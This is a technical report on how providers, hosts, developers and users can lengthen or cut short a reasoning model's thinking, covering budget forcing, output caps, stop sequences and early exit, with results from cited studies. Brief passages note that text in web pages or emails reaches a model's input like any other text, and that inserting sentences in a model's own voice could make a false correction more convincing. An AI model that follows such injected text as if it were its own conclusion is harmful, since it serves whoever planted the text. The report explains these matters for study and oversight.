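# Outside control over a deployed chatbot's reasoning length and conditional actions

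## How a deployed chatbot generates its reasoning, and who can affect it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that estimates what comes next in a text. It writes one token at a time, each a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Most current chatbots use reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Since the reasoning and the answer are both written token by token, someone with the right access can change them midway by making the model continue, cutting it off or inserting words, without retraining it. Without that access, a person can only ask the model to write more or less.

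The provider is the company that trains a closed model and runs it on its own servers. An outside party is anyone else. Outside parties' control depends on whether the system accepts the setting they choose, whether the model follows it, and whether they can check.

Reasoning models reached the public in late 2024. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with popularising them and notes that DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later, along with details of how to train one. In 2025 Anthropic let developers set a token budget for Claude's reasoning, which its guide, *Extended thinking*, at first described as a maximum. Anthropic now calls the budget a target, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject it with an error. Developers instead choose an effort level, a named setting such as low or high, to request less or more work without fixing a token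 count. OpenAI also left more to the model. It said in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 Instant could "decide when to think before responding" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and by July 2026 the GPT-5.6 models had five or six effort settings each. Developers also lost access to the full text of Claude's reasoning. In October 2025 Anthropic still returned it for one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers now get a summary or nothing.

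### The decoding loop

The program that drives the model is the decoding loop. It repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model all the text so far: the instructions, the user's message and everything the model has already generated.
2. The model returns a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the loop turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. Whoever runs the loop chooses the temperature $T$; a low one concentrates the probability on the top few tokens.
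3. The loop picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities.
4. It appends that token to the text and goes back to step 1, unless the token is one that tells it to stop.

Users never see the stop tokens, or the handful of others that give the output its structure. OpenAI gives an example in its format guide for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Given the question "What is 2 + 2?", the model first generates a tag for its "analysis" channel, a line of reasoning that says this is simple arithmetic, and a marker that ends the message. It then generates a new message with the tag "final", the answer, and a token that stops the loop. A different stop token means that the model has requested a tool, such as a weather lookup. The software around the model then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and restarts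 the loop.

The analysis channel contains reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before or between its visible outputs. Many other reasoning models enclose these tokens in a pair of dedicated markers, the second of which is the end-of-thinking marker. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reports that models learn this layout in training and that their reasoning often exceeds 5,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred when a user simply tells a model to think step by step.

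The end-of-thinking marker is an ordinary token with some probability at every step, and the reasoning ends when the loop selects it. Whoever runs the loop can therefore make the reasoning continue by blocking that token.

Suppose a user asks what 12 pens cost at three for $2. The right answer is $8, but the model has so far reasoned that 12 × 2 = 24. Three tokens could come next, with these invented probabilities:

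| Next token | Probability | Chance of ending on $8 after this token |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking marker | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| "So" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If nobody interferes, the chance of the right answer is 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.16. Now suppose the person running the loop blocks the marker by setting its score to minus infinity. The other two tokens take over its probability in proportion, so "Wait" rises to 0.67 and "So" to 0.33, and the chance of $8 becomes 0.53. Inserting "Wait" outright brings it to 0.75. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases. One token differs, and every later probability depends on it. (Had the reasoning already reached $8, the same block would have given the model a chance to talk itself out of it.)

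In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. They blocked the marker that would have ended its reasoning and appended "Wait", and the model recounted and answered three. They chose this single example to illustrate budget forcing, their method for holding reasoning to a chosen length, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

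The loop also allows gentler changes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that lowered the scores of "wait", "hmm", "however" and similar words without banning them. It reports that responses on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were about 1,000 tokens shorter, with roughly the same accuracy. A "Wait" can help a model correct an answer, but many that models produce unprompted seem to do little.

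### What counts as an inference-time intervention

Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. From here on, this report uses the term "inference-time intervention" broadly, for any change someone makes to a model's output during generation without changing the model's parameters. Blocking the marker and cutting the output off at 500 tokens are both examples.

Training changes a model's parameters, and the change persists into every later conversation. In the *s1* work, Muennighoff and colleagues first trained an existing model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then blocked markers as the model generated text, which left its parameters unchanged.

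Ordinary prompting doesn't change the model's parameters either, but it happens before generation starts and works only through the model's response to the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore treat their method as separate from prompting, and compare it with prompts that tell the model how long to think. A model can exceed a length limit stated in its prompt, but it can't produce more tokens once the generation loop stops running it.

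*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in its title more narrowly, for a form of activation steering that adds a chosen vector to some of the model's internal values at each token to make its answers more truthful. Unlike blocking a token, this method requires access to the model's internals.

### Who the parties are

The provider runs the decoding loop of a closed model and can do anything to it. Everyone else has some part of that access:

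- A host of an open-weight model runs a model that another company has published. The host has the loop, the parameters and the raw reasoning. OpenAI, in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, asks hosts not to show that reasoning to end users, but the host decides.
- A developer builds a product on a provider's model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The developer writes standing instructions and fills in the fields of each request.
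- A user types messages and moves whatever controls the product offers. In ChatGPT these include a slider for how much the model thinks, whose range, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains, depends on the user's plan.
- An evaluator tests a model for capabilities or dangers. Some evaluators have no more access than a developer, while others get more by arrangement with the provider.
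- A regulator makes rules for providers and usually touches no part of the generation. It depends on what providers and evaluators report.
- The author of a document that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, gets text into the model's input without having an account or asking anyone.

In gpt-oss, the system message takes priority over the developer's instructions, followed by the user's and then tool output, which is where text from a web page would appear. The model has to apply this ranking itself when instructions conflict. The generation loop doesn't enforce it, and processes a sentence from a web page like any other text to continue from.

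### Where a setting acts

An outside party's setting can act in the decoding loop, the request, the prompt or the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls and feeds back the results). Where a setting acts matters more than its name, because the location determines whether the model can influence the setting's effect.

Settings in the generation loop are strictly enforced. The clearest example is the output cap, a hard limit on all generated tokens, including reasoning. Claude never generates past it, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. But OpenAI warns developers that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, so they pay for reasoning and get no answer.

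Settings in the prompt are text, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. In gpt-oss, for example, a line in the system message, "Reasoning: high", sets the effort level.

Fields in a request can be confusing because they look alike but are handled differently. In a request to Claude, the output cap goes to the generation loop, while the effort level goes into the prompt. Developers can see the effect of this in their bills. Providers store the work they have done on the opening part of a prompt so that they needn't repeat it when the next request opens the same way. In one of Anthropic's examples, changing only the effort level between two requests changed the prompt, which made the stored work useless, and the system had to process 3,546 tokens again. Open-weight hosting works similarly. In vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, the *harmony_utils*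 code takes the effort value as an input when it builds the prompt's opening text. Other request fields, such as the one that names the model, reach neither the prompt nor the loop.

The harness also sets binding limits, but only on the model's actions. It can hold any payment above $100 until a person approves it, whatever the model has written. When Claude uses tools, each request within a turn has its own output cap, so the cap doesn't limit the cost of the whole turn. A developer who wants to limit that total has to add up the cost of the requests in the harness.

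### Accepted, obeyed, verifiable

A setting is accepted if the system takes it without an error. Claude Opus 5.5 does not accept token budgets, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept an effort level of "none".

A setting is obeyed if the output changes as specified, but an API can accept a setting without this happening. Anthropic says that if a developer switches Claude's thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API disables thinking for that request without raising an error. A developer who tried to turn thinking on would therefore get no warning that it was off. An output cap doesn't depend on the model obeying it, because the generation loop stops at the limit.

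A setting is verifiable if the outside party can establish, from evidence it holds, that the setting took effect. What the system reports back can be misleading evidence. For example, OpenAI lets developers change the effort level partway through a conversation on some models, but the response still shows the level from the original request.

A user may type "think longer" and get a longer answer without being able to see the reasoning. The fact that the system accepted the request is very little evidence that the request affected the reasoning, because a chat window accepts any text.

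It is unclear whether the model obeyed. It may have reasoned more, since Anthropic tells developers that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a user's message encourages Claude to think on that turn. Or the question may have gone to a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 had a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model partly based on phrases like "think hard about this". Or the model may have reasoned the usual amount and then padded its answer, taking "longer" as a request about the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites a finding by Yueh-Han and colleagues that models largely fail to follow instructions about their reasoning text but readily follow instructions about the final answer. The instructions about reasoning concerned what it should include, omit or sound like, not its length, so the finding only makes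 padding plausible.

The user can't tell these apart, because a longer answer fits all of them. But a developer can send a batch of questions with and without the phrase and compare the number of reasoning tokens used, which Anthropic and OpenAI both report for each response. That would show the phrase's average effect, though not what happened on a particular turn.

It would also depend on the provider's own token count. *CoIn* (2025) points out that users pay for hidden tokens they cannot verify, and that a provider could overstate the number or pad the reasoning with filler. It proposes that an outside auditor check fingerprints of the hidden tokens, a method that caught inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases in experiments. But the auditor needs fingerprints of text that only the provider has. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes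 estimating the hidden length from outside, which requires less from the provider but produces an estimate instead of a count.

A host who typed the same words into an open-weight model could read the reasoning and count its tokens, but would learn only that the model wrote more. As *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) observes, padding can persist even when the reasoning is fully disclosed, because someone still has to judge whether the extra tokens contributed anything to the answer.

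## Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Forced continuation means blocking the end-of-thinking marker so that the model has to go on reasoning. It takes four steps:

1. The model reasons as usual, and the loop checks each new token before adding it to the text.
2. When the token is the end-of-thinking marker, the loop discards it.
3. The loop appends a word such as "Wait" instead, and the model continues from there.
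4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the reasoning reaches a chosen number of insertions or a chosen number of tokens. The loop then lets the marker through, or inserts it, and the model answers.

The limit in step 4 can be a number of insertions or a number of tokens. If the operator limits insertions, the length still depends on the model, which may write 50 tokens after a "Wait" or 5,000. A token limit makes the length exact, but the loop may cut the reasoning off mid-thought.

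People who can't edit the loop can use a clumsier version. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) let a model finish its response, cut the response at the first sign that the model was wrapping up, and added "Wait". They then sent the question and the edited response back for the model to continue. This requires a system that accepts a prefill (text placed at the start of the model's own turn), but no control over individual tokens.

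### The s1 experiment

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the technique in January 2025 on a model they called s1-32B, which they built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight chat model. They collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write reasoning and an answer for each, and kept 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and varied. They didn't require the answers to be correct, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 as correct. Training on these examples was enough to make the model reason at length before answering.

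Their main test was AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model scored 50.0% when it stopped by itself and 56.7% when forced to continue. The gain was two problems, from 15 to 17, in a single run, and could easily be noise. When the same team compared two versions of their training data on these problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, forced continuation raised the score from 56.6% to 59.6%. The AIME gain had flattened by six insertions, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

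The paper also proposed three measures for comparing ways of controlling reasoning length. Let $A$ be a set of test runs, each identified by the number of reasoning tokens it used, and let $f(a)$ be the accuracy of run $a$.

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{a,b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

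$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

Control is the share of runs whose length stayed within the limits the operator set. Scaling is the difference in accuracy between two runs divided by their difference in length, averaged over every pair of runs, so a positive value means longer runs tended to do better. Performance is the best accuracy any run reached. Budget forcing scored 100% for control, 15 for scaling and 56.7 for performance. Stating a token limit in the prompt scored 40%, −24 and 40.0.

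The scaling and performance measures can hide a decline. Suppose a model scores 40% with 2,000 reasoning tokens, 50% with 4,000 and 44% with 8,000. The slopes between each pair of points are 5, 0.67 and −1.5 points per thousand tokens, which average about 1.4. Scaling is positive and performance is 50%, even though the score fell six points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. An operator who looked only at these measures might keep adding tokens.

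### What later tests found

Within months, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found the decline. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, they forced three small open-weight models to keep reasoning on three sets of maths problems. All three models were distilled, meaning that their makers had trained them on the output of a larger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, normally answered 82.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K correctly, using 385 reasoning tokens on average. Forcing it to continue raised its accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but with much more forcing, accuracy fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

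That last figure is about 40 times the model's natural length, on problems for schoolchildren, so the drop there may be unsurprising, but accuracy rose and then fell with all three models on all three problem sets. On the harder MATH500, the smallest model gained 1.5 points when it was forced from 2,657 tokens to 4,983. At 16,109 tokens, six times its natural length, its accuracy was 78.3%, down from 83.2% without forcing.

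Aghajohari and colleagues found no initial rise at all on AIME 2024. They restarted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 20 times per problem. Its average reasoning length grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and its accuracy fell steadily. They also tried larger models from the same family and added science questions and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). They averaged 128 responses per problem, which makes these percentages much steadier than a single run on 30 problems:

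| Model size | AIME 2024, unforced → forced | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

They conclude that forcing doesn't suit this family of models. That seems right for the two smaller models but goes too far for the largest, which gained slightly on three of the four tasks.

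Bigger models may not benefit more from forcing. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the same 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 and found that its accuracy with forcing was about the same as its normal accuracy, which agrees with the table. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did worse with forcing. The researchers give no accuracy figures for the forced runs, so the size of the loss is unclear.

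More recent models don't look much better. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B further on maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They capped each training attempt at 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to attempts that hit the cap without an answer. When given a 64,000-token limit on AIME problems, the trained model still used only about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original model used 27,000 and scored 30 points higher.

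To test whether forcing could recover those 30 points, the team removed the trained model's end-of-thinking marker and answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. With a 4,000-token limit, it fell by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA Diamond, presumably because the extra reasoning used up the available tokens before the model could answer again.

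Zavidnyi and colleagues take this as a sign that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely taught it to stop early. The evidence for that is a bit thin, because the insertions added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens in total, and the forced model still used less than a third as many tokens as the original. The test does show that a "Wait" may add little reasoning. If the model received all four, it wrote fewer than 700 tokens after each before trying to stop again. Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested trying forced continuation on a model trained with reinforcement learning, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeated the suggestion, but four insertions did little, at least for this model.

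### Why more reasoning can lower accuracy

Every forced continuation gives the model a chance to change its answer, for better or worse. Suppose a share $p$ of its answers is right. Forcing overturns a share $r$ of the right answers and repairs a share $q$ of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

$$p' = p(1-r) + (1-p)q,$$

which is higher than $p$ only when $(1-p)q > pr$.

Suppose $p = 0.70$, $r = 0.10$ and $q = 0.15$. Out of 100 answers, the model on average spoils 7 of the 70 that start out right and repairs 4.5 of the 30 that start out wrong. Accuracy drops to 0.675 because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair, even though the model is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

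With these values of $r$ and $q$, the break-even point is $q/(q+r) = 0.60$. Forcing raises a model's accuracy if it starts below 60% and lowers it if it starts above, and repeated rounds at the same rates move it towards 60% in either case. This suggests that forcing should help more on hard tests than on easy ones, although a hard test may also lower $q$, because a model can't correct its answers to problems it doesn't know how to solve.

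If the model corrected wrong answers and overturned right ones at constant rates, its accuracy would either rise steadily or fall steadily. Ghosal and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, so the rates must have changed from round to round. The first "Wait" probably leads the model to fix its careless slips, so later rounds have few left to fix but can still overturn any right answer. For accuracy to fall from 87.3% to 70.3%, the model had to lose at least 19% of its right answers.

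Ordinary reasoning loses far fewer right answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that a small model had a right answer early on but ended with a wrong one in 2.5% to 3.8% of its attempts at maths problems, compared with 7% ($pr$) in the invented example. In the same paper, when "Let me redo the solution carefully." was inserted at points where the model already had the right answer, it ended up correct in 95.8% of cases, compared with 94.8% without the insertion, a difference well within the margin of error. A single request to check again therefore seems fairly harmless, and the trouble comes from repeating it.

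Aghajohari and colleagues give an example of forced reasoning going wrong. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 113 to a geometry problem after 9,287 tokens. When they forced it to continue, it checked its arithmetic and confirmed 113, and when they forced it again, it gave the same answer. The third time, it looked for a better method, reopened parts of the problem it had already settled, and got contradictory lengths. It noted the conflict, wrote that it had to check, and changed its answer to 15.

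When a model abandons an answer it had confirmed twice, part of the reason may be that models often write "wait" on their own after a mistake. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) prepared pairs of partly finished solutions, identical except that one contained an arithmetic error, and recorded whether a model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. One version of OLMo-3, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, did so after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. Forced continuation inserts the word whether or not there is a mistake. Nothing in the text shows the model that somebody else put it there, so the model continues as if something may have gone wrong.

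The effect of a "wait" also depends on when it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides the "wait"s that models produce unprompted into those before and those after the probability of the answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to introduce a new line of thought, while after the jump the model mostly double-checks or restates what it has. A forced "Wait" is inserted when the model is about to stop reasoning, so it usually comes after the jump. That would explain why many insertions produce a few hundred more tokens and the same answer.

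### Better reasoning or a wider spread of answers?

Ghosal and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses differently. They argue that forcing makes the model's answers more varied, which raises the score for a while without improving the reasoning.

Their argument rests on a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward is a bell curve with its peak at the ideal answer $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$. Write $d$ for the distance between $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_r$, and $s^2$ for the sum of the two variances. The expected reward is then

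$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the ideal one, spreading the answers out puts more of them near the ideal, and the reward rises. The reward peaks when $s = d$, then falls as the answers scatter too widely. The paper calls the early gains an illusion because the mean $\mu_\pi$ does not change.

To test this, the team sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

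So heavy forcing does make answers less consistent, but that doesn't show what caused the early gain. A model that repairs some answers and spoils others will also be less consistent, so the two accounts predict the same entropy figures.

Picturing answers on a line also makes the spread explanation look stronger than it is, because a near miss on a line earns some reward, while a maths test gives no credit for 112 when the answer is 113. A model guessing blindly among the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem would be right about once in 1,000 tries. For accuracy on GSM8K to rise by five points, the new answers must have been right much more often than chance would allow, which takes some actual reasoning. Users also benefit, since each gets one answer and that answer is now more likely to be correct.

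There is also some evidence that the inserted words matter, not just the extra length. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker twice without adding any text, accuracy dropped from 93.0% with no forcing to 90.2% on MATH500, and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. When they blocked it twice and added "Wait" each time, the scores were 93.0% and 59.6%. These were single runs, though, and the two methods differed by nine questions on GPQA Diamond.

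A better experiment would raise the temperature until a model's unforced answers were as varied as its forced ones, and then compare their accuracy. If the unforced answers showed the gain too, the spread explanation would be right. Until someone runs this experiment, the most likely explanation is that the first one or two insertions fix some real mistakes and heavy forcing mostly adds noise.

The paper is more convincing about how to use a fixed token budget. With 16,000 tokens per question, Ghosal and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model make several independent attempts at each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 10.1 points over normal reasoning, while using the same budget for repeated "Wait"s lowered it by 11.8. The s1 paper had favoured one long chain of reasoning over voting, but its main comparison was between s1-32B and votes by the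 original Qwen model, which hadn't had the reasoning training. Voting also needs no access to the decoding loop, so a developer can use it with a closed model by sending the same question ten times and counting the answers.

### When forcing is worth trying

The clearest gains came from models that stopped early on problems they could solve. The s1 model had been trained on only 1,000 examples of long reasoning, and the smallest distilled model used just 385 tokens on a GSM8K problem. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that prompting models to recheck their work helps little if they already check it themselves, and mainly encourages second-guessing. Even the largest gain in any of these tests, the 6.7 points on AIME 2024, was modest, amounting to two problems.

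An operator could in principle do better by forcing more reasoning only when the answer is doubtful, since that lowers $p$ for the answers affected. Nogueira and colleagues built a version of this. When the model tries to stop, the program makes it state a final answer and looks up the probability of each token in that answer. If the lowest probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.99, the reasoning may end. Otherwise the program replaces the marker with "Wait". They still found limited practical benefit, and the forcing used up most of the tokens their early-stopping method had saved.

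A host can test whether forcing helps on its own tasks by running a batch of questions with known answers and inserting "Wait" zero, one, two or more times. At each step, the host can count how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones and how many wrong answers it corrected. Once more answers become wrong than are corrected, another "Wait" uses more tokens and lowers accuracy.

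## Forcing a model to stop reasoning

Whoever runs the decoding loop can also end a model's reasoning early. The four common methods are an output cap, a stop sequence, a forced answer, and early exit, which ends the reasoning once the answer looks settled. Depending on the method, the user may get a complete answer, a partial one, or none.

An example from Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, makes the differences easy to see. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, a problem about two people, Darrell and Allen, whose ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The question was how old Allen will be in ten years. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and correctly answered 109. The team also cut copies of that reasoning at earlier points and made the model answer from what it had:

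| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer by 512 tokens and spent the rest of its reasoning confirming it. (99 is Allen's age now, so the model had apparently forgotten to add the ten years.)

### Four ways to stop

In this example, an output cap of 300 tokens would stop the model while it was still reasoning, and a user who sees only answers would get an empty response. With a cap just above 1,060 tokens, the answer might begin and then break off mid-sentence. Unless the prompt states the limit, the model has no information that the cap is near, so it can't wrap up in time.

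Caps are still useful as a backstop. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that wrote "wait" 577 times and repeated one paragraph 180 times until it reached its maximum context length, the most text it can handle at once. It never gave an answer. A lower cap would have ended this failure sooner, but the user would still have had no answer. As a gentler remedy, the team raised the probability of the token that ends the output, which was already among the five most likely tokens in 87.5% of the cases they examined where models began another round of a loop. This shortened responses by up to half, and they report that accuracy held up.

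A stop sequence is a string of characters, such as a line break or "END". After each new token, the loop checks whether the text contains the string. If it does, the loop stops and usually removes the string before returning the text. Stop sequences suit outputs with a predictable shape, where the string appears where the operator expects it. But if the stop sequence is a line break and the loop also checks the reasoning, a line break there will end the output before the answer begins. A model that never writes the string will continue until it stops by itself or reaches the cap. Dong and colleagues used a stop sequence to end each trial answer in the table at its first line break. The average answer length ranged from 4.3 to 11.0 tokens across their models and tasks. Without the stop sequence, some models added explanations, and the average reached 42.6 tokens in the worst case.

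The loop forces an answer by inserting the end-of-thinking marker and a cue such as "Final Answer:", and the model continues from there. The user gets a complete answer based on unfinished reasoning. In the example, forcing an answer at 256 tokens would give 112, and the answer would not show that the model had stopped reasoning too soon.

Early exit prompts the model for trial answers as it reasons and forces a final answer once the trial answers satisfy some rule. A rule requiring two identical answers in a row would give the user the wrong answer, 99, after 128 tokens, while requiring three would give the right answer, but only after 1,024 tokens. Each trial answer takes four or five tokens, so the three-answer rule would have saved fewer than ten tokens overall.

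### What a model does after a forced stop

Cutting a model's reasoning short can be worse than skipping it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the first, the model reasoned normally until it reached a token limit, when the loop closed any unfinished reasoning and inserted "Final Answer:". In the second, the loop started the model's turn with a dummy reasoning block containing only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model wrote out its solution straight away, under a similar limit.

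With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a US school mathematics contest, the model scored 51.3% without the reasoning block and 28.9% with it. The reasoning version was probably still exploring when it hit the limit, while the other had spent its tokens on a solution. With around 3,500 tokens and one attempt per problem, the model did better with reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, it did better with reasoning even on small budgets. The researchers attributed this to skipping the block barely shortening the output there. A host with a tight token limit should probably skip the reasoning on maths problems instead of cutting it off, but the evidence comes from one family of models.

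A forced stop closes the reasoning block, but it doesn't prevent the model from reasoning in its answer. Zhang and colleagues limited the reasoning of small distilled models to 500 tokens on MATH500 and found that the full response often ran to 2,000 tokens or more. That was longer than with a limit of 1,000, because the models had moved the work into the written solution. An operator who halved the limit to save money would have paid more. (The perfect score for control that Muennighoff and colleagues gave budget forcing counted only reasoning tokens, so it would not have registered the problem.)

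*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same finding in other models. The researchers recorded the full reasoning of Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small on maths and programming problems, cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and inserted the end-of-thinking marker. Accuracy mostly improved the later the cut came, so unfinished reasoning usually helped. But on AIME and LiveCodeBench, early cuts made some answers up to ten times as long as normal, which the researchers call reasoning leakage.

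They also tried adding a cue that required an immediate answer in a fixed format. In maths, this tended to shorten the answers but lower their accuracy, which suggests that the leaked reasoning had been useful. In programming, it made little difference because the models kept reasoning in their code comments.

Some models keep reasoning after they have given an answer. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 525 long reasoning examples and tested it on GSM8K, with limits of 256 tokens for each reasoning step and 512 for the final answer. One problem was to calculate a farmer's daily income from selling eggs. When prompted for the final answer, the model correctly wrote $18. It then wrote "However", raised the possibility of days when the eggs ran out, and was still going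 back and forth when it hit the limit in the middle of a sentence.

Between 75% and 87% of this model's outputs were incomplete, depending on how many steps it had. After reinforcement learning that penalised unfinished responses, the range was 27% to 37%. These figures overstate how often a user would go without an answer, because they include reasoning steps that an inserted "Wait" had cut off. The first model still got 62% of the problems right when 87% of its outputs were incomplete.

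A stop sequence would have fixed the egg problem. If the loop had stopped at the first line break after the answer, the user would have received only "$18". A stop sequence wouldn't help with a model that reasons in its answer before giving the result. In that case, the operator has to either pay for the extra tokens or cut them off with a cap.

### Interrupting with a request or new information

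An operator can also interrupt without closing the reasoning. Wu and colleagues inserted requests such as "Please answer faster" partway through and let the models continue. Qwen3 and gpt-oss generally wrote less afterwards, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy held up on easy problems, but on AIME and LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 and gpt-oss sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the request came 90% of the way through, the model sometimes used more tokens discussing it than it would have needed to finish.

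The same team tested what happens when the facts change while the model is reasoning. They gave the model a wrong or incomplete version of each problem, then supplied the correction during its reasoning. In one programming problem, the model first read that a jury gives scores from 0 to y, and later that the scores start at 1. The initial instructions had warned the model to expect updates.

Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%. In roughly 80% of the errors, the model doubted the correction and continued with the original version. The 80% is approximate because another model, GPT-5, classified the errors, and the researchers checked its labels only informally. gpt-oss showed very little of this doubt.

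The researchers then added a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying that it had received an update and had verified that the update came from the user. This fully solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH500 and narrowed the gap on the harder tests, presumably because the model treated the sentences as its own earlier conclusion. If so, they would probably make a false correction more convincing too, but the researchers tested only genuine corrections.

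When the extra sentences were included, continuing from the correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again. For gpt-oss on programming problems, the total never exceeded 110% of the original reasoning length, and accuracy stayed about the same however late the correction came. Interrupting can therefore be worthwhile, depending on the model and the wording. These results cover only open-weight models, because the closed models' APIs did not let the team intervene during the reasoning.

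### Stopping when the answer looks settled

A fixed limit stops the model's reasoning at the same point on easy and hard questions. Early exit is meant to save tokens by stopping the reasoning only when the model has already solved the question.

Nogueira and colleagues built their certainty rule mainly to force a model to stop reasoning. The program checks the certainty of a trial answer every 1,000 tokens and ends the reasoning once that certainty reaches the threshold, without waiting for the model to try to stop. They tested the rule on AIME 2025 by replaying saved reasoning, so that any difference in accuracy came from the stopping alone. With a threshold of 0.99, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 46.6%, compared with 47.7% without early stopping, and saved about 1,060 tokens per question. With a threshold of 0.96, it scored 44.7% and saved 1,760 tokens.

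The accuracy loss at a threshold of 0.99 is small but looks real. Early exit did worse in 25 of 64 runs through the test and better in 8. A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had the same accuracy at every threshold from 0.96 to 0.99, because its certainty was nearly always close to 0 or 1. A threshold that is cautious for one model can therefore be meaningless for another, and a certainty of 0.99 doesn't mean the answer has a 99% chance of being right.

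Early exit also has to beat the much simpler method of stopping the model's reasoning at the same length on every question and forcing an answer. Dong and colleagues compared the two on 15 combinations of model and task. They tuned every method to lose at most 5% of questions, counting a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but gets it wrong when stopped. The fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average. A policy that chose among four rules, each based on a single signal such as high confidence or repeated answers, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 cases.

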